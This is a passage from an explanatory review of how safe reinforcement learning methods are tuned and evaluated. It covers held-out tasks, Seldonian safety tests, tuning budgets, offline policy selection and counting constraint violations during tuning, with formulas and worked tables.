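The AlgoPerf competition used held-out tasks on a larger scale to test algorithms that train neural networks, though it involves no reinforcement learning or safety constraints. Each task, called a workload, combines a dataset, a network and a target score, and an algorithm wins by reaching the target quickly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, added randomised workloads to represent problems that nobody had tuned for.

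*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from 18 entries by 10 teams. In the main division, entrants submitted either a range for each hyperparameter or a list of five configurations, and had to use the same ranges or list on every workload. The organisers then tried five configurations per workload and kept the fastest. They repeated this five times with different seeds and took the median. With eight public workloads and six held-out variants, an entry needed 14 × 5 × 5 = 350 runs.

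The organisers created the held-out variants after entrants had frozen their code. Each variant changed a public workload slightly, for example by using a different activation function. Algorithms earned no points on the variants, but one that failed on a variant lost its score on the corresponding public workload. In the main division, this rule cancelled seven scores, or about 8 percent. Dropping the rule would have made only two entries swap places.

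This could mean that the entrants had not overfitted, or that the prospect of unseen variants had discouraged them from doing so. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations from the results. They recommend replacing the six variants with one or two additional public workloads, because the variants took a lot of computing and engineering. Their results are only weak evidence that a safety method would transfer to new tasks. A robot that has learned to avoid hazards and must now push a box faces a much larger change than a network with a new activation function.

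### New data for the safety test

Separate seeds and tasks make a cost estimate more honest, but they don't determine how far below the limit it should be. Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), include an explicit test for this. The user specifies a safety requirement and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of returning a solution that violates it. For a cost limit $d$, the requirement is

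$$\Pr\bigl(J_C(\pi) \le d\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns and the probability covers the randomness in its data.

The algorithm splits its data in two and uses the first part to find a candidate with high return that seems likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. Because the second part was not used to find the candidate, a lucky result in the first part cannot help the candidate pass.

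One common version of the bound comes from Student's t-test, and researchers could apply it to the cost of a configuration on new seeds. The configuration would pass if

$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le d,$$

where $\bar{C}$ is its average cost over $n$ seeds, $s$ the standard deviation across them and $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution. With ten seeds, a standard deviation of 9, a limit of 25 and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the margin is about 5.2. The measured cost would have to be 19.8 or lower.

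Many published results would fail such a test. At a limit of 10, the plain gradient update in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues had an average cost below the limit on all four navigation tasks. These are the upper bounds for its ten seeds:

| Task | Average cost | Upper bound | Passes at 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 11.0 | No |
| Goal | 9.1 | 10.5 | No |
| Button | 7.8 | 8.7 | Yes |
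| Push | 8.9 | 11.0 | No |

A safe method can fail the test if there is too little data. For example, a configuration with a true cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 9 would pass at a limit of 25 only about half the time with ten seeds, but about 90 percent of the time with thirty.

The t-test also assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which may not hold when failures are rare. In the earlier example of a configuration with rare, high-cost failures, there is a 60 percent chance that none of ten new seeds would show a failure. The configuration would then pass with an upper bound of 20, although its true average cost is 35.

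Thomas and colleagues also describe bounds that need no assumption about the shape of the data, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires cost to have a known range. In Safety Gym the range is 0 to 1,000 per episode, so a margin of 5 would take about 60,000 observations. Researchers can collect that many episodes from one trained policy in a fast simulator, but they cannot train that many policies. Strong guarantees are therefore much more realistic for a particular policy than for a training method, even though in most papers researchers want to make claims about the method.

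### A worked protocol for two methods

Researchers could combine these ideas to compare a new method with PPO-Lagrangian on Safety-Gymnasium. The example below uses the first difficulty level and the point robot, with one task from each of four families. The cost limits come from the list that Spoor and colleagues recommend, so the new method's developers did not choose them.

| Use | Task family | Strict limit | Loose limit |
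|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Circle | 20 | 150 |
| Tuning | Goal | 15 | 40 |
| Testing | Button | 50 | 150 |
| Testing | Push | 10 | 50 |

For each method, the researchers try ten configurations on Circle and Goal at both limits, with five seeds each. They discard any configuration whose cost, plus a margin, exceeds the limit in any of the four combinations of task and limit. They rank the rest by return in each combination and choose the one with the best average rank. If none qualifies, they choose the one that exceeds its limits by the smallest percentage on average.

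They then freeze everything, including the network, the length of training, the code for both methods, the safety test and the number of test seeds. Only after this do they run the two chosen configurations on Button and Push, with 20 new seeds at each limit. The counts per method are:

$$\text{tuning: } 10 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 200, \qquad \text{testing: } 20 \times 2 \times 2 = 80.$$

The two methods together need 560 runs. Spoor and colleagues used about 23 processor core-hours per run, so the total would be roughly 12,900 core-hours.

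The researchers report return, cost and the safety test result at both cost limits, even if the better method changes between them. This should be a general rule, since the best method changed with the limit on five of the eight tasks in the earlier comparison. Two limits cannot cover every use, but reporting both makes it harder to present an advantage at one limit as a general one.

A method may still train with a target stricter than the limit, such as 45 instead of 50, to leave room for the margin in the safety test. Researchers can tune this target like any other hyperparameter, while the test limit stays the same for every method. This separation would also have removed the ambiguity in the cart-and-pole comparison between D-ATACOM and its baselines.

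If researchers revise their method after seeing its results on Button and Push, those families have become tuning tasks, and the revised method needs a test on other families, such as the speed-limit tasks. Repeated safety tests cause a similar problem, because each attempt gives an unsafe configuration another chance to pass by luck.

### Freezing the rule instead of the value

The main objection to this protocol is that the best multiplier depends on the task, so a frozen starting value or step size may fail on Push even if the method is sound. The test would then mostly measure how closely the test tasks resemble the tuning tasks.

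Newer AlgoPerf results show that this is also a serious problem for neural network training. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 configurations of four algorithms on nine workloads and compared the best single configuration for all nine with the best configuration for each. Higher scores mean faster training.

| Algorithm | One configuration for all | Best for each workload | Share kept |
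|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when each optimizer is tuned separately for each workload, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when each must use a single configuration for all nine. Some of the drop in score from separate tuning to a single configuration may not be real, because a separate winner for each workload means nine chances for a lucky result to raise the score. But the researchers chose the single configuration using the same nine workloads, so it might do worse on a tenth.

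Researchers can answer the objection by freezing the tuning rule and its budget instead of the hyperparameter value. Entrants in AlgoPerf's main division did this by committing to a way of choosing configurations, which the organisers then applied to each workload. In the safety example, the rule might be to try five multiplier step sizes with five seeds each, discard those whose cost plus a margin exceeds the limit, and choose the one with the highest return among the rest. If none remains, the rule would choose the step size with the lowest cost. The researchers develop the rule on Circle and Goal, then apply it unchanged to Button and Push. They train the chosen configuration on 20 new seeds, as before.

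This adds 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 100 runs per method, bringing the total to 760 runs, or about 17,500 core-hours. The final seeds still reduce the risk that a good result is due to luck, and the new tasks test whether the tuning rule works beyond the task families used to develop it. Both methods get the same number of tuning attempts, so a method that has to try fifty step sizes to find a good one will do badly.

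Freezing the rule makes the claim weaker, because a good result means only that the method works on a new task after 25 trial runs at each limit, some of which may be unsafe. Those runs are acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot, or in the data centre cooling system that *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* uses as an example, where testing even a handful of settings can be unrealistic. For those uses, the frozen value is the more relevant test, and a failure caused by the wrong multiplier counts against the method. Papers could report both results, since the gap between them shows how much a method depends on tuning for each task.

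### Users who tune for their own task

Someone who runs a single warehouse has little reason to care how well a robot's settings work in another building. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which adapts an algorithm to the conditions in which people will use it, from overfitting, which adapts it to the evaluation at the expense of those conditions. A warehouse operator who tunes on an accurate simulation of the warehouse is fitting, and needs only new seeds and a safety test to check the result.

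Benchmark papers are different because few people need to solve the benchmark task itself, such as making a simulated point robot press buttons. Readers want to know how well the method will work on another task after a reasonable amount of tuning. Freezing the tuning rule measures this more directly than freezing the hyperparameter value or allowing unlimited tuning on the benchmark.

### Compute and worn-out test sets

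Tuning takes more computing than separate testing. In the version with a frozen value, testing accounts for 80 of the 280 runs per method, and researchers would need most of the other 200 to tune the method anyway. Tuning the baselines as thoroughly as the new method adds more runs than separate testing does, because it doubles the total. Scoring all the entries in the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors, and the organisers suggest saving 40 percent by repeating each search three times instead of five. Safety researchers should be more careful about using fewer seeds, since cost can vary too much for even ten seeds to show whether a policy is feasible. Faster simulators such as CRAX are a better way to save computing time.

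Held-out tasks also become less useful as more researchers use them. Once a paper publishes results on Push, other researchers can build on the ideas that worked there. If fifty teams test methods on the same held-out tasks and readers remember only the best result, the field has selected from fifty results, even if each team tested only once. Rerunning the winner with new seeds does not remove the part of its lead that comes from a close fit to Push. Most safety researchers already know Button and Push, so the worked protocol offers less protection than one that uses tasks nobody has seen.

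Sampling new environments for each evaluation would keep a benchmark informative for longer, although designers could still adapt to the distribution. Secret tasks give better protection, but only until the organisers reveal them. A yearly competition with new task families could work, but it would take considerable engineering work. No study appears to have measured how quickly safety benchmarks become less informative with repeated use.

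### What researchers have tried on safety tasks

Some safety research already uses parts of these protocols. Spoor and colleagues use new training runs and paired cost limits, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* includes written tuning rules. Thomas and colleagues applied Seldonian algorithms to insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, with a safety requirement about dangerously low blood sugar.

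No published study appears to have tuned safe reinforcement learning methods on some task families, frozen the tuning rule and its budget, and then tested the methods on other families at several cost limits. AlgoPerf provides most of the evidence that this proposed test is workable, while the evidence that it would change rankings comes from general reinforcement learning.

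## Reporting how much tuning was done

Testing on new seeds and tasks can correct an inflated score, but it doesn't show how much tuning came before the test. Suppose two methods both earn a return of 20 on test seeds, one tuned over four configurations and the other over four hundred. Anyone using either method on a new task will probably have to repeat the search, and four hundred trials may be impractical if each one takes a week or could damage a robot. Readers therefore need to know the tuning budget, which is the number of configurations and runs used to choose the reported configuration. If a paper has no separate test, they also need the budget to judge how much of the score could be luck.

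### The expected best result for a given budget

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed replacing the single best score with a curve. For each budget $n$, the curve gives the expected score of the best of $n$ randomly chosen configurations. It takes no extra training because it reuses the scores from a completed random search.

Let $\hat F(v)$ be the share of tried configurations that scored $v$ or less, and $\hat F(v^-)$ the share that scored strictly less than $v$. The best of $n$ draws is at most $v$ only if every draw is, which has probability $\hat F(v)^n$. The expected best score is then

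$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\bigl(\hat F(v)^n - \hat F(v^-)^n\bigr).$$

Take four configurations that scored 10, 12, 15 and 20. With two draws, the probabilities that each of these is the best score are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 12 \times 3 + 15 \times 5 + 20 \times 7}{16} \approx 16.3.$$

One draw gives the average, 14.25. Four draws give 18.2 rather than 20 because the formula is based on sampling with replacement, which leaves a 32 percent chance of never picking the best configuration.

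Now suppose that the configuration with a return of 20 exceeds the cost limit. The user keeps the best feasible configuration drawn, but has none if every draw is the one with a return of 20. With two draws, this happens with probability 1/16. If at least one draw is feasible, the expected best return is $(10 \times 3 + 12 \times 5 + 15 \times 7)/15 = 13$.

| Configurations drawn | Expected best, ignoring cost | Expected best feasible return | Chance that none is feasible |
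|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.25 | 12.3 | 25% |
| 2 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 6% |
| 4 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 0.4% |

The third column leaves out failed searches, so a safety paper would also need to report the last column. Otherwise, a method that earns 15 in one configuration out of fifty and breaks the limit in the rest would look excellent at every budget.

The curve still includes the bias from picking the best of several noisy scores. If ten configurations are equally good but each has only three runs, the curve will rise with the budget even though tuning does not improve true performance.

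Even so, the curve can show that a comparison depends on the budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of two sentence sentiment classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below ten configurations, and a neural network did for larger budgets. Their best accuracies were close, at 39.8 and 40.5 percent.

### Equal budgets and sensitivity to tuning

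When two methods have different tuning budgets, the result is easier to interpret if the one with the smaller budget wins. Dodge and colleagues point out that tuning the winner more would not change which method wins, whereas a win for the method with the larger budget could come from the method, the budget or both. Authors who cannot tune every baseline thoroughly could therefore give their own method the smallest budget.

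Researchers still usually aim to give each method an equal tuning budget, but they have to decide what to count. In the sentiment experiment, one training run took 39 seconds for the neural network and under 2 seconds for logistic regression, so testing the same number of configurations took far more computing for the neural network. Established methods also benefit from years of experience with which values are worth trying. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is any simple way to make such comparisons fair, and concentrate on getting researchers to report what they did.

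Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much of a method's performance depends on tuning it separately for each task. They rescale scores so that the 5th percentile of all results on a task becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score of configuration $h$ on task $e$, and there are $E$ tasks, the sensitivity is

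$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h).$$

This is the average score when every task gets its own best configuration, minus the average score of the best single configuration. An invented example with two tasks shows how it works:

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

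Tuning each task separately would select A for task 1 and B for task 2, for an average of 0.85. The best single configuration is C, which averages 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.15. Adkins and colleagues also define "effective hyperparameter dimensionality", the number of hyperparameters one must tune to get close to a method's best performance.

One study used over 4.3 million training runs to compare variants of PPO that rescale quantities such as the agent's observations or its estimates of future reward. The variants that raised PPO's tuned performance also raised its sensitivity, and the others made little difference to performance, although many researchers had believed that this rescaling made PPO easier to tune. Sensitivity here is the score lost by using a single configuration for every task instead of tuning for each one. If a variant raises the tuned score by 0.05 and the sensitivity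 by 0.10, the score with a single configuration falls by 0.05.

This measure must be adjusted for safety methods because a configuration with a high return may break the cost limit. Suppose C breaks the limit on task 2, while the other configurations stay within it on both tasks. The best usable single configuration is then B, and the sensitivity rises from 0.15 to 0.20. For some methods, no single configuration will stay within the limit on every task. The difference then can't be calculated, and the paper should report that instead.

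With few seeds, a method tends to look more sensitive than it is, because separate tuning gains more from lucky runs. Adkins and colleagues ran each configuration 200 times, far more than safety researchers normally can.

For a single hyperparameter, a plot is often enough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends plotting performance against a wide range of values. A flat curve means the hyperparameter is easy to set, and a curve that peaks at the edge of the range means the search may have missed the best value. A safety paper would need one curve for return and another for cost, with the cost limit marked.

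### Hidden trial runs in offline learning

Tuning budgets matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from stored data because new trials would be dangerous or expensive. A hospital, for example, may be unable to try even one untested treatment policy on its patients, let alone thirty to find the best. Yet researchers have commonly done the equivalent in simulators, running a policy for every hyperparameter setting in the environment. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) points out that this breaks the assumption that makes the problem offline.

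Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, define the online evaluation budget as the number of trained policies that researchers run in the environment. They used another team's published results to calculate the expected best return at different budgets. The table gives their figures for the simulated robot Hopper. Behaviour cloning imitates the actions in the stored data, and the other four are offline reinforcement learning methods.

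| Method | Policies trained | Budget 1 | Budget 3 | Budget 8 | Budget 15 | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 2,507 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | – | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | – | 1,795 |

A conventional paper would report only the last column, where CQL's return is 30 percent higher than that of behaviour cloning. But behaviour cloning does better for anyone who can run no more than three policies. Part of CQL's lead over PLAS comes from its having twice as many configurations. The lead is 325 points in the last column but only 96 when both have a budget of 15. In their own comparisons on energy management, finance and industrial control tasks, with equal search budgets, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov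 again found behaviour cloning competitive when the budget was small.

Their calculation treats a policy's performance as known once someone has run it. In practice, a single episode gives only a noisy estimate. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, therefore count episodes instead of policies. They distinguish four problems that researchers have all called offline learning:

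- training one policy and deploying it unchanged
- training several policies and running them in the environment to choose one before deployment
- deploying one of several policies and switching between them according to how they perform
- deploying one policy and continuing to train it on new data

According to Jackson and colleagues, many papers implicitly work in a setting where researchers choose a policy before deployment, but they set no limit on the number of test episodes and often don't record how many they used. Some also use different hyperparameter ranges for different tasks, which amounts to proposing a new method for each task. Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a range for every hyperparameter, and require those ranges to stay the same on all datasets.

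To evaluate a method, the researchers train 20 policies with randomly chosen configurations and record many episodes of each. They then simulate a user who has eight of these policies and can run one episode at a time. A standard selection algorithm picks which policy to run next, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After each episode, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. They repeat the simulation 500 times. Because they report the policy's true average, its lucky episodes during the search do not inflate the result.

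None of the ten existing algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. On the datasets that did not involve simulated robots walking or running, the three algorithms that learn a model of the environment always ranked sixth or lower and never beat behaviour cloning. Their developers originally evaluated them only on walking and running tasks.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On one Hopper dataset, Jackson and colleagues found a group of "distractor policies" that had lower average returns than the best policies but higher returns in their luckiest episodes. Suppose a good policy always earns 90, and each distractor earns 100 in half of its episodes and 40 in the other half, for an average of 70. If the user runs one episode each of the good policy and one distractor and picks the policy with the higher return, they pick the distractor half the time, and the expected true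 return is 80. With three distractors, at least one will probably have a good episode, so the user picks a distractor 88 percent of the time and the expected return falls to 72.5. The user can correct the mistake only by running repeated episodes of the same policies.

Brief tests of many policies can mislead in the same way about cost, because a policy that occasionally crashes looks safe in most single episodes.

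### How offline safety studies choose their policies

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the DSRL benchmark, which much of the research on offline safe reinforcement learning uses. The benchmark provides stored data for 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the MetaDrive driving simulator and Bullet-Safety-Gym. The standard evaluation trains every method with three seeds at each of three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two.

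Setting the limits in advance makes it harder for authors to pick limits that suit their method. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses the same limits and number of seeds. But the benchmark divides each cost by its limit, averages the three ratios and counts a method as safe if the average is below 1. A method with ratios of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 would pass with an average of 0.9, even though it exceeded one limit by 50%.

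The benchmark does not set a tuning budget. Liu and colleagues list the main hyperparameters of their baselines but do not report how they chose them or how many alternatives they tried. One baseline, CDT, uses the same settings on all tasks, which limits how closely those settings could fit any one task.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces O3SRL, a method meant to avoid the online trials normally needed to choose a fixed penalty weight. O3SRL switches between a few weights, ranging from zero to some maximum, while it trains on stored data, and gradually learns which to use more often. In the main results, on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost limit of 5, it was the only method that met the limit on every task.

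However, O3SRL has its own settings, and its developers used results from the environment to choose at least one of them. They compared lists of two, five and ten penalty weights on six tasks that also appear in the main results, and adopted the list of five because it gave the best balance of return and cost. They defend the maximum weight of 5 and the number of training steps between switches with similar comparisons on all eight main tasks. The batch size is 1,024 on four of the tasks and 512 on the other four, and they give no reason for the difference. In Jackson and colleagues' terms, using environment results to choose settings is closer to choosing a policy before deployment than to learning without any trials.

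The developers also partly check for luck by comparing their three-seed results with averages over six seeds. O3SRL still met the limit on all eight tasks, so its safety at this limit does not seem to be due to luck with the first three seeds. The choice of five weights looks less secure. On a task called AntRun, five weights had a return of 0.33 with three seeds, compared with 0.24 for two weights and 0.29 for ten. With six seeds, the return for five weights was only 0.22.

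The six-seed averages cannot come from adding three new runs to the original three. On the DroneCircle task, the original runs had an average cost of 0.23 times the limit. Adding three runs with zero cost would lower the average to about 0.12, but the paper reports 0.02. The developers may have retrained or retested the original policies.

They also tested O3SRL on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, and it met the limit on six. If they kept the settings from the first eight tasks, this is reasonable evidence that the settings carry over to other tasks.

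### Constraint violations during tuning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, tuning costs time and computing power. In safe reinforcement learning, it can also cause the harm that the method is supposed to prevent. Every trial run of a poor configuration on a physical robot may involve collisions, but papers usually count violations only for the configuration they report. The full count for $K$ configurations with $n$ runs each is

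$$V_{\text{total}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{k,i} + V_{\text{final}},$$

where $V_{k,i}$ is the number of violations in run $i$ of configuration $k$ and $V_{\text{final}}$ the number in the final run.

Counting the violations in trial runs can reverse a comparison. Suppose method A causes 10,000 violations in its final training run and method B causes 20,000, so A looks twice as safe. If A needed 20 trial runs averaging 15,000 violations each, and B needed two averaging 25,000, then A's total is 310,000 and B's is 70,000. Someone who has to tune on the real system would cause far fewer violations with B.

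For example, O3SRL's developers trained comparison policies with five fixed penalty weights on DroneCircle, where the cost limit was 5. From the smallest weight to the largest, the average costs per episode were about 91, 83, 12, 0 and 0. Someone choosing between these policies would pick the fourth, which had the higher return of the two safe ones, and could truthfully report a cost of zero. But testing all five for 20 episodes each would have produced a total cost of about 3,700.

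The order of the search also affects how much harm tuning does. A cautious engineer could start with the largest weight and reduce it until the cost went over the limit. That search would end with the third policy, after a total cost of about 250 instead of 3,700. Reporting only the number of configurations tried, three instead of five, would leave out most of the difference in harm.

O3SRL would have incurred a cost of about 23 over 20 episodes on this task, so adjusting the weight during training avoids nearly all of the harm from testing fixed weights. But the search for a good maximum weight did produce unsafe policies. With a maximum of 2, the average cost was 13 times the limit on DroneCircle and 8 times the limit on a similar task with a car. The maximum that was chosen accounts for less than 4 percent of the total cost across all eight tasks and the three maximums tested.

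These violations all happened in a simulator. If a developer tunes entirely in simulation and then deploys one policy, harm occurs only if that policy fails in the real world. The simulated count matters if users will have to tune the method on their own equipment, because it gives a rough estimate of the damage they should expect. The estimate could be too high, since an engineer would stop a robot that kept hitting things, or too low if the real robot is harder to control than the simulated one.

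Researchers could also give each method the same budget of violations, counted as unsafe steps across tuning and training combined, and stop it when the budget runs out. This would reward methods that need little tuning or can be tuned cautiously. It would be a poor measure where violations differ in severity, unless the cost signal reflects the difference.

### Choosing settings without trial runs

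Researchers could avoid these violations if stored data were enough to identify a good configuration. Paine and colleagues tested this on ten simulated control tasks, including some with a robot arm and a humanoid. They trained 256 policies per task using behaviour cloning, CRR and D4PG, which does not keep the policy close to the actions in the data. They estimated each policy's return from the data alone, then ran the policy for 100 episodes to check the estimate.

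The estimates directly from training were too high on every task. In extreme cases, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best among the three methods but were the worst. Fitted Q evaluation, a separate estimation step after training, reduced the errors considerably. With it, the estimated ranking of behaviour cloning and CRR policies had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks. D4PG's policies remained hard to rank on the humanoid tasks.

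One of the paper's main measures is less strict than a fully offline choice. It takes the five policies with the highest estimates and compares the best of them with the best policy overall, which assumes that someone can run those five to find the best. Fitted Q evaluation also has its own hyperparameters, and Paine and colleagues describe choosing them offline as an open problem.

They tested only return, and safety makes the problem harder. Researchers can choose the policy with the highest return if the estimates rank the policies correctly, but checking a cost limit requires accurate values. Suppose three policies have true costs of 20, 30 and 40, and the estimates are 12, 22 and 32. The ranking is correct, but the policy with a true cost of 30 would pass a limit of 25. Liu and colleagues make a related point about training on DSRL. Small errors in estimated value rarely matter much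 in ordinary offline learning, but underestimating cost can produce a policy that takes far too many risks, and overestimating it can produce one that does almost nothing.

Methods that adjust the penalty during training avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to choose a final penalty weight from estimated costs. They still need settings that control the adjustment, such as O3SRL's maximum weight or the step size of a Lagrange multiplier, but these may work over a wider range than a fixed weight does. On DroneCircle, maximums of 5 and 10 both kept O3SRL's cost well below the limit, while a maximum of 2 failed badly. A user with only stored data could choose a high maximum to be safe and accept a somewhat lower return. This is more practical than finding the right fixed weight, but the evidence comes from online tests on benchmark tasks and may not hold elsewhere.

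### Checklists and unreported searches

Dodge and colleagues suggest a checklist for papers that involve a hyperparameter search. It covers the range of each hyperparameter, the best configuration, the number of configurations tried, how the values to try were chosen, and how the best configuration was selected. It also includes the expected best score as a function of the search budget. The list builds on a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, made compulsory for submissions in 2019.

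Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, and none reported every item on their checklist. While 74 percent gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, only 10 percent gave the number of configurations tried and 8 percent the ranges searched. Most readers could copy the chosen settings but could not tell how much tuning had gone into finding them. The survey is old and comes from another field, so it cannot show how often safety papers leave out the same details.

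A checklist for safety papers would need additional items, such as every cost limit the authors tried, the number of trial episodes they ran in the environment, the violations in those episodes, and the number of configurations they rejected for exceeding the limit. For offline methods, authors could also state whether they used any online results to choose settings, including settings taken from earlier work on the same tasks.

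All of this relies on authors to report their own budgets accurately, including informal experiments. Outsiders can sometimes make a rough check by running their own random search and counting how many configurations it takes to match the published score. Dodge and colleagues did this for BiDAF, a program that answers questions about a text. Their expected best score reached the published one after 55 configurations, which took about 18 days on a graphics processor. The original paper had reported neither its search method nor its budget.

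Such an estimate depends on the ranges that the outsiders search, and skilled developers may have reached the same score with fewer trials. It is therefore a better measure of how hard the result is to reproduce than of how much tuning the original authors did. A time-stamped record of the experiments throughout a project, which Dodge and colleagues mention as an earlier proposal, would show the tuning more directly. If training software created the record automatically, authors could report failed runs and their violations without having to remember them. The record would still leave out what the authors had learned about the benchmark in previous projects.
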